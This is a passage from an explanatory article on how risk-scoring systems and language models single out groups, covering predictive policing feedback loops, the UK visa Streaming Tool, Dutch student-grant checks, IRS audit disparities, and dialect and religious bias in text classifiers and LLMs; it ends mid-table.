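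Ensign and colleagues put numbers from the same data into their urn model. Oakland's busiest district had 609 recorded drug incidents, 87 times as many as the 7 in a district they picked at random, but estimated daily drug use differed by a factor of only 1.6. The simulation removed each ball with a probability of 1 percent a day, to imitate software that learns mainly from recent records. When the records contained only crimes that patrols had discovered, the simulated police ended up going only to the busiest district. Patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have gone there 61 percent of the time. Giving equal weight to residents' reports reduced the error, but by the equation above, that district's share of patrols would still settle at about 66 percent.

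The researchers also tested a correction in which the software ignores a larger share of the crimes police discover in districts they visit more often. It ignores 90 percent of those found in a district police visit on 90 percent of days, and 10 percent where they visit on 10 percent of days. With two districts, this cancels out the effect of unequal patrols. In the simulations, the split of patrols between the districts then settled near the estimated split of drug use. A benefit agency could do something similar by comparing the number of frauds found per check instead of the total.

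The correction depends on officers discovering crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search more people per visit in one district, the number of crimes per visit is also skewed. An agency also cannot assume that reports from the public are accurate. Lum and Isaac note that residents' trust in the police varies between neighbourhoods, which affects how much crime they report. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail in these conditions.

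### Visa refusals as evidence of risk

In the urn model, the records grow only when an officer finds a crime. A British system for sorting visa applications counted officials' own refusals as evidence of risk, so its records could grow even when no one had found a crime.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began using its Streaming Tool in 2015 to rate visa applications red, amber or green. In *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, Bolt (2020), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes a database that gave scores for nationality, for immigration offences linked to similar applicants over the previous 12 months, and for details such as occupation, age and travel history.

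Applicants from a list of nationalities automatically received a red rating. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that a nationality could join the list if the Home Office associated it with many "adverse events", such as overstaying a visa, working without permission or having a visa application refused. Officials refused red-rated applications more often, and each refusal counted as another adverse event against the applicant's nationality.

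This kind of feedback loop can keep a group under extra scrutiny even if the gap between groups doesn't grow. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally reliable, but only one country is on a risk list, so its applications are marked red. In this invented example, officials refuse 40 percent of red applications and 10 percent of others, and they list a country when its refusal rate exceeds 25 percent. The listed country's 40 percent refusal rate keeps it on the list, while the other country's 10 percent rate keeps it off.

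In the real system, grant rates differed widely between ratings. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, from 2017, gives results for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February of that year. Officials granted 96 percent of 13,560 green applications, 81 percent of 3,662 amber ones and 49 percent of 6,421 red ones. Red applications were 27 percent of the total but about 74 percent of the refusals.

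These figures alone don't show that the red rating caused refusals, because the tool may have identified applications that were weaker anyway. But the office's working practices encouraged officials to follow the rating. Croydon's daily target was 75 decisions for green cases and 25 for red ones, so officials had about three times as long for each red case. An official who wanted to grant a red application also needed a manager's approval. When inspectors disputed some decisions in 2017, managers appeared to defend them by pointing to the rating.

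However, officials often granted applications that the tool had rated red. Bolt reports that they were granting 55 percent of red-rated African visitor applications in 2019, and the inspectors were confident that a red rating did not mean automatic refusal. In an internal review of Indian applications in 2018, the Home Office found that officials had granted 65 percent of the red ones and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter".

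The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020, arguing it was discriminatory and that its feedback loop made it irrational. The Home Office denied discrimination but withdrew the tool that August, before a judge ruled. The department had not disclosed the weights, so outsiders could not work out how many nationalities were on the list because of earlier refusals.

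Leaving refusals out of the data would have broken this loop, but the problem of selective labels would have remained. Refused applicants do not travel, so nobody can find out whether they would have overstayed. Even perfect records of overstaying would cover only the people officials let in.

The replacement system initially ignored nationality and used four facts about the applicant, such as previous travel and the length of the planned stay. The Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination in October 2021, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). The Home Office says the current version sorts applications by complexity and does not decide them, according to *An inspection of overstayers*, carried out in 2025.

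### When coincidences add up

Some screening systems compare a person's movements, purchases or contacts with lists of suspicious ones and flag anyone who has enough matches. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows mathematically why requiring many matches may not protect innocent people, and why the false positives can fall mostly on one group.

Suppose a system checks 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches on at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching on each attribute. The probability that an innocent person matches on 15 attributes chosen in advance is about $3 \times 10^{-35}$. But the system counts matches on any 15 attributes, and there are about $7 \times 10^{32}$ ways to choose 15 from 1,000.

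With $k$ attributes and a chance $p$ of matching on each, an innocent person has $\lambda = kp$ matches on average, which is 5 here. When $k$ is large and $p$ is small, the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The probability of reaching the threshold $m$ is

$$q \approx 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

This gives 0.000226, so the system would flag about 226 of every million innocent people. If the same city contained ten terrorists and the system flagged them all, about 4 percent of the people flagged would be terrorists.

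The chance of a match can vary from person to person. In one of Pollanen's illustrations, a match means that a person has visited a place where police have recorded a crime. In a district with 10,000 map squares, where each resident visits 10, the chance of a match is about 0.5 percent if police have recorded crimes in 5 squares and about 2 percent if they have recorded crimes in 20. Innocent residents will therefore match more often where police record more crime, whatever the reason for the extra records.

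Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people with exactly these chances of a match, 0.5 and 2 percent, on each of 100 attributes. With a threshold of three matches, the system flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second. The chance of a match is four times as high in the second neighbourhood, but the number of false positives is about 23 times as high. The same formula gives the results for stricter thresholds:

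| Matches required | False positives, 0.5% chance of a match | False positives, 2% chance of a match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,400 | 32,300 | 23 |
| 4 | 175 | 14,300 | 82 |
| 5 | 17 | 5,300 | 306 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1,660 | 1,170 |

Raising the threshold from three matches to six cuts total false positives from nearly 34,000 to under 2,000, but the ratio between the neighbourhoods rises above 1,000. Each additional required match multiplies the ratio by almost four, because residents of the second neighbourhood are four times as likely to produce each match.

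The stricter threshold cuts the chance of a false alarm for residents of the second neighbourhood from 32 percent to 1.7 percent, but almost everyone the agency now investigates lives there. An agency that ranked people by their number of matches and investigated the top 1,000, as Rotterdam did with its risk scores, would produce a similarly lopsided list.

In the example with 1,000 attributes, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 226 per million to less than one. Pollanen's argument that adjusting the threshold cannot solve these problems is therefore too strong as a claim about the total number of false positives. But the higher threshold would also miss more guilty people, whom Pollanen leaves out of the main results by treating everyone as innocent.

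The argument is stronger as a claim about the gap between groups, at least when everyone faces the same threshold. Requiring three matches in the first neighbourhood and six in the second would roughly equalise the numbers of false positives. Pollanen objects that separate thresholds would only build unequal data collection into the rules, and that the way to achieve parity is to collect data equally.

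Collecting more data also makes an old threshold less strict. Pollanen describes a border system that checks 100 attributes, each with a 1 percent chance of a match, and flags people with at least five matches. At first it would flag about 0.4 percent of innocent travellers. If the number of attributes grew by 50 percent a year and nobody changed the threshold, it would flag more than half of innocent travellers after four years.

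### How real scoring models differ

The calculations assume that every attribute is a yes-or-no match, that all matches count equally, and that each match is independent of the others, whether they belong to the same person or to different people. Pollanen tried a match-counting rule on census records of 30,162 Americans, using 15 indicators that included high income, self-employment, a graduate degree and foreign birth. Pollanen did not test the predictions on an operational surveillance system.

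Many of these indicators tend to occur together, as a degree and a high income do. At most thresholds, the rule therefore flagged more people than the formula predicted. With a threshold of six matches, for example, it flagged 5.9 percent of people instead of the predicted 3.7 percent.

The gap between groups also widened as the threshold rose. Men in the census category "Asian-Pacific Islander" had the most matches on average, and Black women had the fewest. The men were 4 times as likely as the women to have at least three matches, and 107 times as likely to have at least seven. The second ratio is very uncertain because it compares 46 of 601 men with 1 of 1,399 women. A list of indicators based on police contacts or unstable housing could rank the groups very differently.

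A trained risk model, such as those used for SNAP and in Amsterdam, gives different matches different weights, and can assign zero weight to a match that is common among innocent people. Training could therefore remove much of the disparity in Pollanen's example if the outcomes came from checks that were equally thorough in both neighbourhoods. But if the outcomes came from records that count unchecked people as honest, and officials had checked the second neighbourhood more often, the matches common there would appear to predict guilt, and training would give them more weight.

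## How can a model single out a group it is never told about?

An agency can delete ethnicity, nationality and religion from its files and still hold names, addresses, school records and family details, which all differ between groups on average. Several of these details together can reveal a lot about a person's origin, even though one alone usually reveals little. A model that uses them may therefore refer one group for scrutiny far more often than others. Britain's model for Universal Credit advances does this with non-UK nationals, although it reportedly does not use nationality.

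### How ordinary facts add up

Suppose a city has 10,000 benefit claimants, and 1,000 of them belong to a minority. Short leases, night work and money transfers abroad are each found among 60 percent of the minority and 20 percent of other claimants. Suppose also that the traits are independent within each group, so that someone who works nights is no more likely than others in the same group to have a short lease.

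| Traits a person has | Minority members | Other claimants | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Short lease | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| Short lease and night work | 360 | 360 | 50% |
| All three | 216 | 72 | 75% |

The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the number of members for every non-member. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by how many times more common each trait is in the group:

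$$\frac{1{,}000}{9{,}000} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 3$$

Three members for every non-member is a probability of 75 percent. A fourth trait of the same kind would raise it to 90 percent.

A risk model doesn't have to calculate this probability. If each trait adds to the score and the agency refers only people who have all three, it will refer 21.6 percent of the minority and 0.8 percent of everyone else. The referral rate is 27 times as high for the minority, even though 784 of its 1,000 members are not referred.

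The result assumes that the traits are independent. If the same people always had all three, the second and third traits would add no information, and the probability would stay at 25 percent. Real traits usually partly overlap, so three of them provide more information than one, but less than the multiplication implies.

### What happens when a variable is off limits

The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral rule is useful to an organisation at least partly *because* it picks out a protected group. Some organisations have chosen such proxies on purpose, but the definition also covers those that know only that a variable improves their predictions.

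Prince and Schwarcz's main example is an imaginary life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Many people probably joined because these cancers run in their families, so membership predicts claims by standing in for genetic information. Most of the customers who pay the higher price are Black. But Prince and Schwarcz would probably not call this proxy discrimination by race, because membership does not predict cancer by standing in for race.

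They propose a statistical test to tell the two apart. An analyst adds the protected characteristic to the model and checks whether the suspected proxy still helps predict the outcome. In the example, membership of the Facebook group should stop predicting claims once the model includes customers' genetic risk, but should remain just as predictive if the model includes their race instead.

If the law bars the insurer from using genetic tests, variables that carry some of the missing genetic information will gain weight, because they improve the predictions. If the insurer also removes family medical history, the most obvious substitute, the weight will move to other variables. Prince and Schwarcz suggest television viewing, spending and location data as substitutes. With more variables and a more powerful algorithm, training can combine many weak substitutes that no lawyer would think to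 remove. *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (Cofone, 2019) similarly argues that blocking information about protected categories will rarely protect people, because other information acts as a proxy.

Prince and Schwarcz call this result inevitable only when the barred characteristic contains predictive information that the model cannot get more directly from permitted data. Genetic risk meets this condition because little else in an insurer's files measures it. If a characteristic predicts an outcome only because it is associated with something measurable, such as having a degree, adding data on degrees should reduce the model's reliance on proxies.

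For benefit fraud, the condition seems much harder to meet. Ethnicity does not cause anyone to misreport earnings, and an agency could record many of the circumstances that do, such as irregular pay. But if officials have checked one ethnic group more often, ethnicity will predict *recorded* fraud even among people with similar pay patterns, and a model trained on those records can give weight to proxies for ethnicity.

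### Three reasons a proxy can work

A trait common in one group may predict an outcome in its own right, only because it indicates group membership, or only because of how officials made the records. In the invented city, the trait is a short lease and the outcome is a reporting error. The table shows the error rates an analyst would find in each situation, first for people with a short lease and then for those without.

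| Why short leases predict errors | Minority members | Other claimants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving often leads to errors | 8% / 2% | 8% / 2% | 8% / 2% |
| Minority members make more errors, whatever their lease | 8% / 8% | 2% / 2% | 3.5% / 2.3% |
| Officials check tenants on short leases more often | 2% / 0.4% | 2% / 0.4% | 2% / 0.4% |

In the bottom row, claimants with short leases and all other claimants have the same true error rate, 4 percent. Officials have checked half of the first group and a tenth of the second, and the agency counts unchecked people as having made no errors.

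Prince and Schwarcz's test distinguishes the first two rows. In the top row, short leases predict errors within both groups. In the second, minority members make more errors whatever the length of their lease, and short leases predict errors in the city as a whole but not within either group, so they stop predicting errors once the model includes group membership. The test does not detect the problem in the bottom row, because short leases still predict recorded errors within both groups there.

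If officials had instead checked minority members more often, regardless of their leases, the minority would have more recorded errors than the majority despite having the same true error rate, like group B in the earlier example. The test would give the same result as in the middle row, and only a random audit could distinguish the two situations.

### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch government pays students a larger grant if they live away from their parents. In 2024 a vocational student received €296.51 a month for living away and €90.85 for living at home. Between 2012 and 2023, the student-finance agency DUO used risk scores to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out.

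Officials wrote the rules of DUO's system by hand, with no learned weights. The rules scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Younger students and those living close to their parents received higher scores. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), DUO applied a factor of 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A student on a basic vocational course would therefore score 50 percent more than a university student of the same age who lived equally far from home.

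Staff then examined the files and chose whom to visit, concentrating on students with higher scores. They looked for signs such as living with a relative or in a crowded home, and generally skipped students in student housing. Inspectors arrived unannounced and could ask students to open cupboards and show them clothes, toiletries and medication. DUO only had to show it was plausible that the student did not live at the registered address, not prove that they lived with their parents. Students who failed the check had to repay about €2,000 for each year and could be fined up to half the overpayment for a first offence.

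In June 2023 journalists reported that 32 lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO, and that 367 of the students had a migration background. These students had chosen to appeal, so the figure did not show how DUO had selected people for checks. Because DUO held no data on students' origins, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied totals for more than 300,000 grant recipients, which the non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed.

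Students had a "non-European migration background" if they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. The algorithm rated them high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), and staff chose them for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students. They were still 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as students with no migration background among those rated high-risk, and 1.8 times as likely among those rated low-risk. Much of the disparity therefore arose when staff made their choices, after the algorithm had scored the students.

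This may have come from the staff's selection criteria, since living with relatives could also be a proxy for origin. The investigators found no new signs that prejudice among individual officials was responsible. But Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that it was already known in 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch.

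In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examined how education, age and distance carried information about origin. They used software to divide 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters with different rates of high-risk ratings, without any data on origin. They then used national totals for every combination of the three facts to estimate each cluster's share of students with a non-European background.

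| Students in the cluster | Rated high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| At university, typically living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| More often in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

Age partly worked in the opposite direction, because DUO gave younger students higher scores, while students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* attributes the bias in the scores to education and distance.

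Distance from the parents' home probably had some predictive value of its own. Among the students DUO had checked, those living near their parents consistently misused the grant more often, and a false address is easier to arrange nearby. But the government told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that education was not relevant enough to justify using it to select students. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense", without objective justification.

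The checks also distorted the records. DUO found more misuse among students with a non-European background, but Algorithm Audit concluded that this was mainly because DUO had inspected them more. Holstege and colleagues had risk scores for nearly 300,000 students but confirmed outcomes for only 3,179. If DUO had replaced its handwritten rules with a model trained on those outcomes, the model could have learned the old pattern of inspections.

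The education minister stopped the use of risk scores in June 2023 and told DUO to select students at random. In March 2024 the government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. That October, a court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory process was invalid. In November the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the system and set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, an average of at most about €6,000 each. Amnesty International notes that the ministry planned to develop a new risk-based system.

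### Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns for audit. Yet in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and 780,000 audits.

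The estimate of each taxpayer's race used the same arithmetic as the invented city example. It started with the share of Americans who are Black, then was adjusted for how common the taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood (a census area, typically of 600 to 3,000 residents) were among Black people and among others. Like the example, the method assumes that these three facts are independent within each racial group, which is probably not quite true.

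This gave each taxpayer a probability of being Black. It was at least 90 percent for 4.4 percent of taxpayers and at most 10 percent for 77 percent of them. The researchers used these probabilities to estimate the audit gap in two ways:

- They split each return between the groups, so that a taxpayer with a 70 percent probability counted as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Splitting returns blurs the difference between the groups, so the true gap is probably larger.
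- They fitted a straight line to the relationship between the probability of being Black and the audit rate. The line implied a gap of 1.34 points between people with probabilities of 0 and 100 percent. This is probably too high, because names and neighbourhoods can also be linked to audits through other factors, such as income.

The researchers checked this reasoning on about 2.5 million returns that they had matched to voter registrations in North Carolina, where most voters report their race. The errors were in the expected directions, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

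Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audits these claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants.

To find out whether this reflected real differences in underpaid tax, Elzayn and colleagues needed results for people whom the IRS had not selected as suspicious. They used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners checked a random sample of returns almost line by line. Black claimants tended to underpay somewhat more than other claimants, but among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, the IRS had still audited Black claimants more often.

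### The choice of what to predict

Whoever builds a model must choose its target variable, the outcome it will predict. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even when they exceed the tax a person owes. It could instead look for the largest total underpayment from any source, including unreported income.

Elzayn and colleagues simulated both choices on the randomly audited EITC returns. For each, they ranked the returns by the relevant amount and selected the top 1.45 percent, to match the real audit rate. They did this once with the amounts examiners had found and once with the amounts a model had predicted.

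| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target variable reversed the gap because the two targets identify different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and examiners found an ineligible dependant on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants' returns. The study suggests that family structure and the credit's rules contribute to this difference. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and a person who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help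 support the child.

The largest total underpayments came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit. These people were disproportionately non-Black. A model that targets overclaimed credits ranks them too low, because much of what they owe is tax on the hidden income.

The gap depended on whether the model counted only overclaimed credits or all underpaid tax. The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because the model predicted how many dollars of credits a return overclaimed, rather than how likely the return was to overclaim at least a set amount, and found that this did not drive it.

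The target also explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would still have been 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns. A missing name could therefore raise suspicion about an eligible parent.

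The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so these simulations do not reproduce its actual model. Elzayn and colleagues inferred the model's target from government documents and from how closely real audit rates matched those in their simulation based on predicted overclaimed credits.

Targeting total underpayment would find more money, about $10,200 per audit in the simulation, compared with $6,000. It would also cost more. The IRS spends on average $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other EITC return, partly because business income takes examiners longer to check. The IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants with its existing staff. In 2023 the agency said it planned to study whether it could audit more business-income issues by mail, which might lower the cost.

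## Do language models link groups to suspicion?

Software that processes text can single out a group much as a risk model that scores claimants' files can. It gives weight to words and grammar instead of changes of address, and some of those words name a group or are typical of how its members write. Researchers first measured this in programs that detect abusive comments, and later in large language models, which generate text. Most of them tested models on prepared sentences, so they measured the models' scores but not whom any organisation then investigated.

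### A group's name as a sign of abuse

A text classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as toxic and harmless. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues examined a classifier that their team at Jigsaw, a Google unit, had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was so rude that it was likely to make someone leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

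The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About 9.6 percent of comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

The same calculation for other words gives smaller shares. All of them are approximate, because the published percentages are rounded.

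| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Comments with the word that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |

The word "gay" predicted toxicity in these records because harmless uses of it were scarce. The classifier had too few of them to learn to tell an insult from a description.

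Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that each affected word appeared in toxic and harmless text in the usual proportions. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences made by putting different identity words into the same templates. For each word, they measured the difference between its false-positive rate and the overall rate, then added up these differences. The total fell by 29 percent, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not reduce the total.

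On ordinary held-out comments, the original classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 96.0 percent of the time, and the corrected classifier did so 95.9 percent of the time. This test did not reveal the problem because few ordinary comments contain these words.

The same problem persists in commercial moderation services. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five widely used services, found that they still relied heavily on group names. As a result, they tended to flag neutral descriptions that mentioned Black people, Jews, gay people or Muslims, as well as posts that argued against hate speech. They also missed hateful posts that used coded language instead of a group's name.

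Such shortcuts can be specific to one dataset. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on several datasets and measured how strongly each model associated particular keywords with each label. In a controlled test, they could tell from these associations alone which of the datasets a model had not been trained on. They did not study words for social groups.

### A dialect as a sign of abuse

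A classifier can also penalise a group that the text never names. African American English is a dialect with consistent grammatical rules that many but not all Black Americans use. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity detector, gave the first sentence a score of 95 percent and the second 6 percent.

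Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. A separate program used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether the tweet was in African American English or a dialect more typical of white Americans. The table gives the share of tweets that the classifiers flagged with a label the workers had not given them.

| Dialect of the tweet | Wrongly flagged as offensive (first collection) | Wrongly flagged as abusive (second collection) |
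|---|---|---|
| African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| White-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |

The first collection was an unusual sample because its compilers had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech list, and the workers labelled 77 percent of the resulting tweets offensive. But Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found disparities in the same direction with classifiers trained on five collections.

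These error rates treat the workers' labels as correct, but an experiment by Sap and colleagues gives reason to doubt them. They asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect each tweet was probably in. Workers who were not told said that African American English tweets could offend someone in 42.5 percent of their ratings, compared with 33.1 percent for workers who were told. If the original workers also misread the dialect, the classifiers' true rate of wrong flags would be higher than the table suggests, and adding more tweets labeled the same way would not fix the problem.

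Companies and researchers can now use language models to label text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, and 18 rated the texts as more toxic. All 19 also rated the texts as angrier, although that difference was statistically significant for only nine. A classifier trained on labels from these models could learn the same associations that Sap and colleagues found in human labels.

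### Stories about Muslims and violence

A language model learns to predict each word in a text from the words before it. If much of the writing that mentions a group is about violence, the group's name will make violent words more probable in the model's output.

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained a keyword such as "shooting" or "bomb", and 66 did. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", 13 to 15 percent of the continuations were violent. They also asked the model to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", and it answered with "terrorist" or a related word 23 percent of the time. It did not give any single stereotype as often for the other five religious groups they tested.

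The keyword count is crude. The list includes "shot", so one of the published continuations, in which two men order shots of vodka, would count as violent. But the researchers used the same list for every religion, so such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions and avoid toxic output. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the experiment on that version and found few violent continuations and only a very weak bias. When they replaced the names of religions with common personal names associated with each religion, violent continuations became much more frequent and the bias against Muslims grew stronger. Names of Muslim celebrities known for something peaceful produced fewer violent continuations, perhaps because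 the model could use information about the individual.

The figure of 66 percent therefore describes a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and it was out of date within two years. It is less clear how much of the association remains in current models. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) notes that relatively few papers examine language models' treatment of religion in depth. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test of six newer models that includes simulated decisions on loans, job applications and refugee claims. However, it can't yet settle the question, because it labels the figures in its results table "illustrative placeholders", and its abstract and main text give different sizes for one of the main effects.

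### Verdicts based on dialect

Personal names brought back a bias that the word "Muslim" no longer triggered. Dialect can have a similar effect, according to Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English, along with unpaired tweets in both dialects. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that the model would continue with a given adjective. For an adjective $x$ and $n$ pairs of tweets, the average difference between the dialects is

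$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in African American English})}{P(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in Standard American English})}$$

A positive value means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. Since the paired tweets have the same meaning, the difference should come from the dialect.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives GPT-4 favoured most were all positive when they asked it directly about African Americans, but all negative when they gave it only the dialect. Larger models understood the dialect better but had stronger negative associations with its speakers. Training on human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, improved the answers about African Americans but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect. As with risk models,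 removing the direct mention of a group left a proxy for it, in this case dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models returned a guilty verdict in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. In a second experiment, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to return a sentence of life imprisonment or death. They returned a death sentence in 27.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8 percent when it was in Standard American English.

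The model had to reach a verdict with no evidence about the crime, which no court would do. This maximized the influence dialect could have, and dialect might matter less in a case file with many relevant facts. The experiment is better evidence that the association exists than of how large its effect would be in practice.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on the same pairs of tweets: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, aggression and laziness. The researchers divided the average difference between paired ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 on this measure is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

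When the models rated the tweets separately, they favoured Standard American English, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When they saw both tweets in a pair together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for organisations that ask a model to rank people against one another.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two teams asked different questions. Hofmann and colleagues asked the models what African Americans are like, while Kondapally and colleagues asked them to rate a tweet after telling them its dialect. A model could describe African Americans favorably and still give the tweet a lower rating.

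In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the method to ten models, two Nigerian varieties of English, and judgements about tenants, neighbours and flatmates. Both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives more likely, but the effects were small (0.18 and 0.12 on a measure similar to Kondapally's). They were only modestly larger than the differences found when the researchers replaced the dialects with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Nigerian Standard English made negative adjectives less likely than Standard American English did.

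Some of the results for Nigerian Pidgin don't look like a stereotype. For example, Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely descriptions of a flatmate. Abdullah and Orji suggest that unfamiliarity plays a part, because the varieties that the models predicted less well also received more negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. But that correlation is based on only four averages, one for each variety, so it would have to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

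The 2026 studies confirm that the bias against African American English persists in models newer than those Hofmann and colleagues tested. They give less support to the claims that the bias is always large or that it appears only when nobody mentions the group.

### From a biased score to an extra check

If an agency investigates only the people with the highest risk scores, even a small bias in the scores could affect who it checks. Suppose risk scores follow a bell curve and writing in a certain dialect raises a person's score by a fixed amount, although the dialect has nothing to do with risk. The table shows how many speakers of the dialect the agency would check.

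| Standard-English writers checked | Dialect writers checked if scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations | Dialect writers checked if scores rise by 0.6 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
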